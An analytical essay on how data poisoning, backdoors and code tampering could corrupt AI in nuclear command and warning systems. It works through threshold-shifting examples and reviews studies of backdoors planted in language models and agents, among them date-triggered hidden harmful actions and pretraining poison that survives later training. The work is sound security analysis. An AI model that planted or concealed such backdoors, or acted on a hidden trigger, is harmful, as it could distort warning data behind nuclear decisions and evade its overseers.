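# Poisoned data, backdoors and tampered code in the AI of nuclear command systems

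## Nuclear command systems and the AI in them

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) refers to the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and direct nuclear forces. In the United States, it includes infrared satellites, ground radars, command posts on land and in the air, and radio links to submarines. The Department of Defense is replacing much of this equipment, and some of the new software will be artificial intelligence (AI).

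AI is open to a form of sabotage that hardly arises with older software. Much of an AI program's behaviour comes from examples rather than a programmer's instructions, so an attacker can corrupt the program by altering the examples. Security researchers call this data poisoning. The result may be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition and does not show up in ordinary tests. An attacker may also tamper with the code that trains or runs the program, or with the file that stores it. No such attack on an AI component of NC3 is publicly known. The concern rests on laboratory experiments, incidents in other kinds of system, and an argument that connects these to nuclear weapons.

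### What NC3 does

The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) lists five functions of NC3. The first is detection, warning and attack characterisation, in which sensors pick up a launch and operators work out what is coming, from where and towards what. The second is adaptive nuclear planning, which means preparing strike options and revising them as circumstances change. The third is decision-making conferencing, which connects the President with advisers and commanders over secure links. The fourth is receiving and executing the President's orders. The fifth is managing and directing forces, which means knowing where they are and being able to move them.

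The Congressional Research Service, in its *Defense Primer* (2026), cites an estimate that NC3 consists of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, spread across the military services, the combatant commands and other parts of the Department of Defense. A statement that "AI is in NC3" may therefore be true of little more than one radar's software.

The system must be designed so that the weapons always work when the President orders their use and never work without such an order. Specialists call this the always/never problem. Measures that help meet one requirement tend to make the other harder to meet. Locks and authentication codes prevent unauthorised use, but each is one more thing that can fail in a war. Procedures that let forces act after a headquarters is lost make retaliation more certain, but they also give more people the means to act wrongly. The "always" requirement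 explains why the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes NC3 as a system that can never be allowed to stop, even during or after a nuclear attack.

Corrupted warning software could undermine either demand. If it suppressed a true warning, leaders might lose the chance to respond. A false report of an attack would not literally break the "never" rule, since a human would still have to give the order, but it could lead someone to give that order without real cause.

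### Rules, learned models and language models

In this field, "AI" can mean at least three kinds of software. The oldest is rule-based automation, in which programmers write out the conditions for each action. For example, a program might report a launch if a heat source is brighter than a set value and moves along a certain kind of path. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, counts such programs as AI. By that definition, AI has been part of nuclear operations for decades.

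Machine learning uses examples instead of conditions written by people. Developers give a program, called a model, a large set of examples (its training data), and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, until its answers fit the examples. Mishra and Reiner explain that in traditional machine learning, engineers choose the features that go into the calculation, such as speed or altitude. Deep learning passes raw data, such as images or signals, through many layers of simple calculations, and the useful features emerge during training.

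Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are deep-learning models trained on enormous amounts of text. They are a form of generative AI, which produces new text, images or other media, while narrower models produce a label or a score.

These differences affect what an attacker can do. A rule-based program has no training data to poison, so an attacker has to change its code or feed it false inputs. An engineer who reads the code line by line has a fair chance of finding a change. With a learned model, the attacker can also poison the training data, and an engineer is unlikely to find the tampering by reading the model's weights, which are just a long list of numbers.

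Mishra and Reiner observe that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. They connect this preference with determinism, the property that the same input always gives the same output. Determinism alone is not enough, because a neural network with fixed weights will also usually give the same output for the same input, but it has no written rules against which anyone could check that output.

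### What is in use and what is in development

The strongest public evidence concerns rule-based software. Mishra and Reiner report that missile early-warning systems use it to identify the launch and trajectory of ballistic missiles from satellite and ground-sensor data, and that human operators then validate the result. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a non-partisan policy organisation, held a workshop for 30 people from government, universities and think tanks. The workshop summary, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), says that the United States uses "classic", rule-based AI in several parts of its nuclear forces, for example to merge data from several command centres for tactical early warning. It says only that the country is "likely exploring" machine learning and deep learning.

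NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack on North America, has a newer system called Pathfinder, which fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a common picture. The data used to be held in separate systems, and Mishra and Reiner write that fusing it lets operators assess threats faster. They discuss Pathfinder under the heading of machine learning, but it is hard to tell from such descriptions how much of the fusion depends on learned weights, or how much of Pathfinder's output is used to assess a nuclear attack in particular.

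Missile-tracking software from the contractor Northrop Grumman is a clearer case of a learned model near nuclear warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the company was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce the number of false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Removing false tracks could help prevent false alarms, several of which have been caused by technical faults in nuclear warning systems, but the software could also remove true ones. It is unclear whether the Space Force has put it into service.

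The most recent plan dates from September 2026, when the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, invited bids for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the requirements. The software should combine live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports, and display results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two. Its alerts should carry a confidence score and be usable whether an analyst takes part in each decision, a human supervises, or the workflow is automated. The Unit also wants the system to be open-source.

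Agahi presents this project as a step towards AI in nuclear early warning. Peck writes about missile defence and threats in space, and does not mention NC3. The two accounts are closer than they seem, because the United States uses some of the same satellites and radars to warn of nuclear attack and to support missile defence. But a request for missile-defence software is weak evidence that such AI will be used in NC3. Bids were due on 24 September, so the request was evidence of an intention rather than of a working product.

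Some proposed uses of AI are outside NC3. The US Air Force wants a single AI interface to maintenance data for its Minuteman III nuclear missiles, which is now scattered across some 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles* (2026). Senior officers also see a key role for AI in the command and control of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. Participants in the FAS workshop nonetheless worried that, where conventional and nuclear forces are entangled, an AI tool adopted for one purpose may spread to neighbouring systems and end up serving another.

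Observers differ on how quickly more will follow. U.S. Strategic Command, which directs the country's nuclear forces, said in a 2024 speech that it was exploring "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to modernise NC3. In 2025 its commander told Congress that it would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Mishra and Reiner see momentum here, since the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) includes an outright argument for integration, provided humans keep meaningful control. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon's High Stakes Nuclear Overhaul* puts the cost of the wider NC3 renewal at some $154 billion from 2025 to 2034, much of it to replace 1980s technology with digital equipment.

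Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, see less urgency. They say nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Participants at the FAS workshop heard a practical reason for slow progress: much of the existing system is too old to run AI. For now, Scharre and Depp's view deserves more weight than the command's statements, because it concerns what the department is doing rather than what it is prepared to explore. It is a poor guide to the 2030s, when the old equipment will no longer be an obstacle. They also mention that AI is already being added to the cybersecurity of NC3. This exception is a concern because an attacker who corrupted a model that watches for intruders would find it easier to hide everything else they did.

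The largest unknown on the American side is whether the United States is considering generative AI for NC3. The FAS workshop could not establish this, though participants thought that language models might suit adjacent work such as training, simulation and war games. Even less is public about the other nuclear-armed states. Most have policies that require human judgement in nuclear decisions, according to Mishra and Reiner, but such a policy does not show what software prepares the information the human relies on. Workshop participants thought this lack of information was itself dangerous, because a state may assume that its adversary has connected automated launch to its warning sensors.

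### How developers make a model

To build a simplified, hypothetical missile-track classifier, developers first collect recorded tracks from radars and satellites and label each one as a missile, an aircraft, a piece of debris or a sensor fault. No country has ever been attacked with nuclear missiles, so the most important examples have to come from test launches, space launches and simulations. Each example then becomes a pair made up of a list of measurements *x* and the correct answer *y*, such as 1 for a missile and 0 for anything else.

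The model is a formula *f*(*x*; *w*) that turns the measurements *x* and the weights *w* into a score between 0 and 1. At the outset the weights are random, or they come from a model that somebody else has already trained. In the latter case developers call the further training fine-tuning. Training is a search for the weights that make the average error over all *n* examples as small as possible:

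minimise over *w*: (1/*n*) × [ *L*(*f*(*x*₁; *w*), *y*₁) + … + *L*(*f*(*x*ₙ; *w*), *y*ₙ) ]

The loss *L* is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the correct answer. The training program takes a small batch of examples, calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. What the model learns about missiles comes from the examples, the starting weights and the design of *f* and *L*, since nothing in the formula refers to missiles. Anyone who can change one of these can change how the trained model behaves.

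Developers next test the model on examples they kept out of training. These examples resemble the data the developers already have, so a model that misbehaves only under a rare condition that the examples don't include can pass without an error. If the model does well enough, the developers save its weights in a model file and deliver it. On the operator's computers, other software loads the file, converts raw sensor readings into the measurements *x*, runs the formula and displays an alert if the score is above a threshold. As new data come in, the developers retrain the model and send out a new file.

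An attacker can interfere at any of these stages, though not always by the same means:

| Stage | What the developers or operators handle | How tampering enters |
|---|---|---|
| Collection and labelling | Recorded, simulated or purchased examples | Data poisoning: the attacker adds or alters examples, or changes their labels |
| Choice of starting weights | A model from an outside supplier | The supplier's model already contains a backdoor, which may survive fine-tuning |
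| Training | The training program and the software libraries it uses | Code tampering: an altered program produces bad weights from clean data |
| Storage and delivery | The model file | The attacker edits the weights, swaps the file, or hides instructions in it that run when a computer opens it |
| Operation | Software that loads the model, prepares its inputs and applies the threshold | Code tampering: the attacker changes what goes in or comes out and leaves the weights intact |
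| Retraining | New data and a new model file | Any of the methods above, with a fresh opportunity at each update |

Unlike poisoning and code tampering, adversarial examples and prompt injection target a finished model that has not been tampered with. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will process. Both need access only to what the model receives in use, whereas poisoning and code tampering need access to the process that produced the model or to the software around it.

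### The argument in five premises

A Federation of American Scientists policy memo, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, briefly makes the case for treating such tampering as a nuclear danger. It argues that AI expands the "attack surface" of NC3, the set of points at which an attacker can try to get in, and that poisoned training data and tampered code "can embed backdoors". It adds that the opacity of large models, the difficulty of telling from the weights what a model will do and why, "can let these exploits spread unnoticed". The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* also lists data poisoning and a larger attack surface among the risks of AI in nuclear operations.

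The memo's paragraph describes no experiment and leaves some steps implicit. Written out in full, the argument is this:

1. AI is entering NC3.
2. Attackers can reach the data, code or model files behind that AI.
3. Tampering with these can plant hidden behaviour in a model.
4. The opacity of the model conceals that behaviour from the people who test and operate it.
5. The behaviour, once active, can affect a nuclear decision.

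Two of these premises go beyond the memo's wording. The term "attack surface" implies that attackers might get in, but does not establish that they can reach a classified programme's training data. The memo attributes distorted early-warning analytics to prompt injection and adversarial examples, not to backdoors. The assumption that a backdoor could have the same effect is natural but needs a separate argument.

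The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold, which can be less likely than it seems even when each premise is likely on its own. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has the data to assign real ones.

The evidence also varies in kind. Researchers can use public models to test whether tampering plants hidden behaviour and whether inspection finds it. Access to the components depends on classified networks, and the effect on a decision depends on how people act under extreme pressure. That effect is hard even to simulate. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* includes a warning that no current model can capture the complexity of the whole enterprise in a real crisis.

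The argument also risks equivocation, because "AI" has to mean the same software in every premise. Rule-based programs are the kind of AI most certain to be in NC3, but they have no training data to poison, and engineers can read their code. Large language models are the most opaque kind, and nobody has publicly shown that NC3 uses them. Narrow learned models, such as Northrop Grumman's track filter, come closest to meeting every premise, but the public record shows only their development, not their deployment.

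The same ambiguity may explain a disagreement between two FAS documents. Participants in the 2025 workshop placed early warning among the low-stakes uses of AI, and they had in mind rule-based software that merges streams of data. The memo places early warning among the uses with "significantly higher stakes", and the concerns it lists are mostly about generative AI. Both judgements can be right because they are about different software. Replacing the rules with a learned model would move early warning towards the higher-stakes category, even if the operator's screen looked the same.

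## Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means choosing some of a model's training examples so that the trained model serves the attacker's aim. The attacker leaves the training program unchanged, and it still lowers the average error on whatever examples it receives. Of the five premises, the claim that tampering can plant hidden behaviour has the best experimental support, because researchers can poison a public model and observe how it behaves. It is harder to say how many poisoned examples an attacker needs, and whether the number for language models also holds for missile-warning software.

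### The attacker's problem

Developers search for the weights *w* that make the loss *L* as small as possible on their examples. An attacker who can add a set of examples *P* to the developers' clean set *D* has a second problem wrapped around that one:

choose *P* to maximise *A*(*ŵ*(*P*)), where *ŵ*(*P*) is the *w* that minimises the average of *L*(*f*(*x*; *w*), *y*) over all examples in *D* and *P*

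The symbol *ŵ*(*P*) stands for the weights the developers will get if the attacker adds *P*. The function *A* measures how well those weights serve the attacker, for instance by the share of a certain kind of launch that the model misses. The attacker works out which model each possible set of false examples would produce, and picks the set that produces the most useful model. *P* is normally limited, for example by a maximum number of examples or a requirement that they look genuine.

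This is a two-level optimisation, because the inner search for weights has to finish before the attacker can judge a choice of *P*. With a large model, every inner search is a full training run, so nobody can try many sets. In most of the experiments below, researchers simply wrote examples that plainly displayed the behaviour they wanted and measured how many were needed to produce it.

### A threshold that moves

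A classifier might give every event a single score and set its alarm threshold midway between the average scores of the harmless events and the missiles in its training data. If the data contains 100 harmless events that average 2 and missiles that average 8, the threshold is 5, and an event that scores 5.5 sets off the alarm.

An attacker now adds 25 false records that score 12 and are labeled "harmless". The harmless average becomes (100 × 2 + 25 × 12) / 125 = 4, the threshold becomes (4 + 8) / 2 = 6, and the event at 5.5 no longer raises an alarm. If most missiles score close to 8, the classifier still catches them. A test set with few events between 5 and 6 would show almost no loss of accuracy.

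The attacker could have succeeded with less false data. Twelve records with a score of 12 would raise the threshold to just above 5.5. But they would be easy to find, because a "harmless" event that scores higher than a typical missile looks wrong, and the finished classifier would flag it. Records with a score of 7 would attract less attention, but the attacker would need 26 of them. Real attacks involve the same trade-off between the number of false examples and how conspicuous each one is.

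The attack's effect also depends on the amount of clean data. If the developers had 10,000 harmless events, the 25 false records would move the threshold only to about 5.01, and the attacker would need 2,500 false records to reach 6. The share of false records determines how far the threshold moves, so a larger clean set makes this classifier safer. Until 2025, most researchers assumed the same was true of large models.

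### Degradation, targeted error and backdoors

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, distinguishes three aims attackers may have when they poison a model.

An availability attack aims simply to make the model work badly. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage by training pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupt. They scored each model by its perplexity on clean text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. The relative increase in perplexity followed a power law, *Cε*ᵃ, where *ε* is the corrupt share of the data and the exponent *a* is not a whole number. They also proved that under smooth textbook conditions the damage should grow with the square of the corrupt share, so reducing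 that share to a tenth would reduce the damage to a hundredth. Under either law, an attacker who wants broad damage has to corrupt a sizeable part of the data, and the damage then appears in ordinary tests. Hershkovitz worries that a slow decline in a military model could pass for natural drift, the gradual loss of accuracy that occurs when the world changes after the model is trained.

A targeted, or integrity, attack makes the model give wrong answers on chosen inputs while leaving its overall accuracy largely unchanged. The moved threshold, which affects only events between 5 and 6, is a crude example. Hershkovitz describes a more refined version that skews the model against a single subgroup of the data. In missile warning, the subgroup might be one type of missile or launches from one region. If that subgroup makes up 1 per cent of the test set, a model that gets all of it wrong can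 still score up to 99 per cent.

A backdoor causes an error only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The one-score classifier could not hold a backdoor, because its single threshold treats all events with the same score alike. A backdoor needs a model that takes in more measurements and is flexible enough to learn an exception to its own rule. Almost all deep-learning models meet both conditions.

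### What is not data poisoning

Honest labelling mistakes can do the same damage as poisoned data. If labellers had mistakenly marked 25 real missiles that scored 8 as harmless, the threshold would still have moved to 5.6, and the classifier would still have missed the event that scored 5.5. The finished model does not show whether the errors were deliberate. Honest errors usually scatter and partly cancel out, while an attacker's errors all push in the same direction. But a badly calibrated sensor also produces errors in one direction, so a consistent pattern does not prove an attack.

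An adversarial example, as described above, fools a model whose weights are intact. Writers on security often confuse this with poisoning. Hershkovitz illustrates hidden poisoning with a well-known experiment in which a sticker on a stop sign made vision software read it as a speed-limit sign. The researchers had altered the sign, not the training data, so the experiment is evidence about adversarial examples. The two attacks need different defences, because screening the training data does not stop a sticker from fooling the model, and checking inputs does not repair a poisoned model.

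Prompt injection acts on a language model after training, through text the model reads while in use. Corrupting live data means feeding false signals to the sensors or to the links that carry their readings. The model may then process the false data correctly, and the problem ends when the false signals stop.

These boundaries blur when a system learns from its recent inputs. Hershkovitz lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a poisoning case because it adjusted itself to conversations with the public in 2016. If operators archive a deceptive radar track with the wrong label and developers later retrain the system on that archive, the live deception becomes data poisoning.

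### Poisoning text from the open web

In pretraining, the first stage of their training, large language models learn to predict text from a collection too large for anyone to read in full, most of it copied from the web. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could alter such collections cheaply. Some datasets are lists of web addresses whose content users download later, so anyone who buys one of those addresses can decide what the users receive. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could have poisoned 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images, this way for about $60. Carlini's team also estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text taken from Wikipedia.

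Text posted on a web page does not necessarily end up in a model's training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed simulated comments through each step between a web page and a training set. About 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled had a comment section. When they inserted text into these sections, 71.9 per cent of it survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of that passed the filters for language and quality. Together, these figures imply that an attempt on a given page would succeed about 0.13 per cent of the time. To place 250 documents in a training set, an attacker would have to try to post on nearly 200,000 pages, which automated posting could do. Advertisements failed because their content never appeared in the extracted text.

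So a determined outsider could poison a few hundred documents this way, but probably not a fixed percentage of a trillion-word collection. The important question was therefore which of the two an attacker needs.

### The finding that 250 documents were enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) answered this question for one simple behaviour. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models received more text, about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned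 documents at random into the clean text and trained every combination three times.

Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The aim was for the model to learn to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. To test this, the team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50.

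With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens for the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters, and 0.0035 per cent for the smallest. The largest model was about as easy to poison as the smallest, even though it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, which suggests that the share of poisoned data did not decide the outcome.

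This is the opposite of what happened in the threshold example, probably because a language model's clean data do not counteract the poison. In the one-score classifier, every harmless record affects the same average as the poison. In a language model, almost no clean document contains the trigger, so even a large number of them gives the model no information about what should follow it. Larger models also learn more from each example, which Souly and colleagues point to as another possible factor.

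The team checked the result with a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a version saved halfway through, and varied the poisoned share between 0.1 and 5 per cent. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples again showed similar attack success rates, whatever the share. However, the attack required more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same training batch.

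Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which normally refuses harmful requests, to comply when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones they needed. For the switch to German in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced an attack success rate above 80 per cent at each of three dataset sizes in the same range. Training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

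Further training weakened the backdoors. When the team continued training the poisoned Pythia models on only clean text, the attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In fine-tuning, the rate fell close to zero when all the poisoned examples came first and enough clean ones followed. The team also fine-tuned poisoned models on examples that contradicted the planted behaviour, pairing German questions with English answers. A hundred such examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and a similar procedure almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. These last results overstate what a defender could achieve, because a defender would not normally know which behaviour to contradict.

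It is easy to read too much into the headline number. The team chose simple behaviours, gibberish and a change of language, partly because they could measure them during training, and left open whether more complex behaviour would need more poison. The models were also far smaller than the largest in use today. The team did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a product.

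### Replications and challenges in 2026

Two experiments from the autumn of 2026 suggest that it does. Both used language-model agents, which carry out commands on a computer as well as writing text.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent so that, once the system date reached a certain year, it took an extra, harmful action without mentioning it. Across 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success better than their share of the data did, but the threshold was higher. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an attack success rate of 90 per cent, and success became common only at about 1,000. The amount of clean data ranged only from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this is a weaker test of dilution than that of Souly and colleagues,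 who covered a hundredfold range.

Their runs also showed two things that the earlier work had not. First, clean data keep a backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successfully poisoned models showed the harmful behaviour on no more than 2 per cent of ordinary requests; when they did, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. Second, chance decided the outcome near the threshold. Four runs with the same data and almost the same final loss had attack success rates ranging from 23 to 99.7 per cent. An attacker who cannot test the finished model would not know how well the attack had worked.

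Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later training. They poisoned only the pretraining text, training the models to run a command of the attacker's choosing, then put them through clean versions of all the usual later stages. With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, the behaviour persisted in the finished agent. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the more effective of two triggers produced it at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests.

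But 0.1 per cent of that text was about 500,000 documents. In a single training run using the less effective trigger, the team cut the number to 2,500, and the share of prompts on which the attack ever worked fell from 20 per cent to 1.4 per cent. Souly and colleagues needed a tenth as many documents to make models produce gibberish, and their attack worked much better.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
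|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining, up to 13 billion parameters | Gibberish after a trigger | 100 | Failed |
| | | 250 | Succeeded at every model size |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo | Switch to German | 50 to 90 | Success rate above 80 per cent |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning, 4 billion parameters | Hidden extra action | Fewer than 750 | No run reached 90 per cent |
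| | | About 1,000 or more | Runs often reached 90 per cent |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining, 4 billion parameters, less effective trigger | Running a chosen command | 2,500 | Worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts in 32 attempts |
| | | About 500,000 | Worked on 20 per cent of prompts in 32 attempts |

These results confirm that the number of poisoned examples matters more than most people assumed. The number needed rises with the difficulty of the behaviour and also depends on the training settings and on what happens to the model afterwards, so it will not always be 250.

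Findings differ on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that the success of their attack rose steadily with model size. Graf and colleagues, who planted a mild preference for one company over another, found that larger models lost more of the effect in fine-tuning. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of it, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. Later training can easily overwrite a diffuse preference but seldom affects a fixed response to a rare trigger. That could explain the difference, but nobody has tested both behaviours in the same models. Graf and colleagues also found that rewriting web text with another model before training, which some developers now do, removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

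The evidence above concerns language models, but the models closest to nuclear warning are narrow classifiers. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) provides the closest evidence for those, with an exact solution to a simplified version of the attacker's two-level problem. Its model sorts inputs into two classes by minimising squared error, and the attacker looks for the lowest trigger strength *α* that achieves a given success rate when a fraction *π* of one class is poisoned. If the classifier works only with fixed features, *α* grows in proportion to *π*^(−1/2), so poisoning a hundredth as much data requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the classifier learns its own features, as deep-learning models do, *α* grows only as *π*^(−1/4), and the trigger needs to be about three times as strong. Experiments on small networks trained on images of handwritten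 digits, clothing and everyday objects also found that feature learning helps the attacker.

In both cases the loss of accuracy on clean inputs shrinks with the square of *π*, so a small attack would barely show up in a normal test. The share still matters in this theory. If the developers collect a hundred times more clean data and the number of the attacker's examples stays the same, the trigger has to be about three times as strong, which makes it easier to notice. Dilution therefore protects a narrow classifier somewhat, though much less than it protected the one-score example.

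### What carries over to missile warning

Military writers already discuss poisoning as a weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should secretly poison the training data of its adversaries' military AI. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that growing military reliance on AI analysis makes it possible to use data corruption as a strategy. Possible consequences, according to Hershkovitz, include undetected forces, false identifications and distorted threat assessments. These are good arguments about incentives, since a state that considers poisoning useful has to expect the same from others, but they do not show that poisoning works on military systems. The four cases that Hershkovitz presents as prominent are a chatbot, a demonstration on public datasets, a propaganda network and a research study on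 drug doses.

The published numbers, such as 250 documents, are a poor guide to how many radar tracks an attacker would have to falsify to poison a missile-track classifier. But the same mechanism probably applies. A flexible model learns an exception from a modest number of consistent examples if nothing in the clean data contradicts them.

When real data is scarce, each record carries more weight, so an attacker needs fewer false ones. If the one-score classifier described earlier had only ten missile records, with an average of 8, two false missile records at 14 would raise that average to 9 and the threshold to 5.5. With 100 genuine records, the attacker would need 20 false ones to do the same. But scarcity also helps defenders, because an analyst can examine ten or even a thousand records one by one and check where each came from, which is impossible with web text. Testing is a harder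 problem, because developers of a warning model may never see a real case of the event it exists to detect, whereas developers of a spam filter can check it against real spam every day.

Simulation makes up for much of the shortage of real launch data, so an attacker might try to corrupt the simulator's assumptions. A simulator turns assumptions about a foreign missile, such as its brightness, speed and path, into thousands of labelled tracks. One wrong assumption about a missile type would affect every track of that type, so the attacker would hardly be limited by the number of examples they could poison, as an outsider posting on the web is. If the developers also draw their test tracks from the same simulator, the test contains the same error and the model passes. An honest mistake in an intelligence estimate would have the same effect. Developers can guard against such errors by checking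 simulated tracks against recordings of real launches, but only for the types of missile whose launches have been recorded.

The strongest reason to doubt that the web results apply is that the public cannot add radar tracks to a classified archive as it can add text to a website. An attacker would need an insider, a contractor, a supplier or a compromised network, and whether isolation rules these out is a separate question. Hershkovitz argues that adversaries need not breach a classified network if a classified model depends on a public dataset or a public base model. This is correct, but it applies more readily to a language model that summarises intelligence than to a track classifier trained from scratch on military recordings.

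Hershkovitz also argues that space sensing is especially exposed because human observers and redundant sensors cannot check a satellite classifier's output. This is overstated for missile warning, since the United States also has ground radars that can detect a missile once it rises into view. The claim is more accurate for the first minutes of a flight and for objects that only one type of sensor can observe.

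Many of the real examples in warning data are recordings of other countries' launches, and those countries decide what they launch, when, and under what conditions. A government that knew a rival was training a model on its tests could try to make them unrepresentative. This would require no access to the archive, so guarding it would not help. Every label would still be correct, because the recordings would show real missiles. In the formula, the adversary chooses *x* for a few points while the defender still supplies *y*.

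This possibility is an inference from how the data arise, and no published experiment has tested it on a warning model. It would also be a weak form of poisoning, because launches are expensive, the adversary has its own reasons to want realistic tests, and it would not learn whether the rival's model had changed. The same effect may also occur without any intent to poison. States have always tried to hide their missiles' performance from foreign sensors, and a model trained on what they allow others to see will lack the information they hid.

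## Backdoors and their triggers

A model trained on unrepresentative launches would misjudge a whole type of missile every time one flew. A backdoor is more selective, because it causes a failure only when its trigger is present. The attacker can therefore influence when the model fails, and until then the operators have no reason to distrust it.

### Two conditions and three measures

Let *w* be the weights that honest training would have produced, *w′* the weights the developers actually have, and *τ*(*x*) the input *x* with the trigger added. The model has a backdoor if

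1. *f*(*x*; *w′*) is about as accurate as *f*(*x*; *w*) on ordinary inputs, and
2. *f*(*τ*(*x*); *w′*) is the attacker's chosen answer for most *x*, where *f*(*τ*(*x*); *w*) would have been something else.

This adapts the definition that *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave for models that a customer buys from an outside trainer. Its first condition is looser, because the customer accepts the model if its accuracy on private test examples reaches some target, which may be well below what an honestly trained model would have achieved. The second condition compares the model with an honestly trained one to exclude inputs that any model would misclassify, such as a stop sign hidden by mud.

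Souly and colleagues measured their backdoors in three ways. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs on which the model behaves normally. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the planted behaviour appears. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model still behaves normally. Suppose a warning model labels 9,890 of 10,000 ordinary tracks correctly, misses 190 of 200 missiles that carry the trigger, and correctly labels 196 of 200 that carry a similar but wrong one. Its clean accuracy is 98.9 per cent, its attack success rate 95 per cent and its near-trigger accuracy 98 per cent. If near-trigger accuracy were low, similar triggers would sometimes set off the backdoor by accident, and it might be discovered.

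A defender who does not know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy. Researchers can report the other two measures because they planted the backdoor themselves.

The attack success rate an attacker needs depends on the goal. To hide ten missiles from the imaginary model, the attacker needs it to miss all ten, because a single detection would give warning. At a success rate of 95 per cent, the chance of that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. An attacker who wants to cause a false alarm needs only one success, so even a backdoor that works 20 per cent of the time would have an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but attempts involving ten similar missiles seen by the same sensor would not be.

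### From a hidden program to language models

Geigel (2013) published an early proof of concept that used a compromised dataset and modified code to train a neural network whose weights also encoded a malicious program. When a particular input arrived, the software ran the encoded data as instructions. The attack was partly a model backdoor and partly ordinary malicious software, because it needed the modified code to work.

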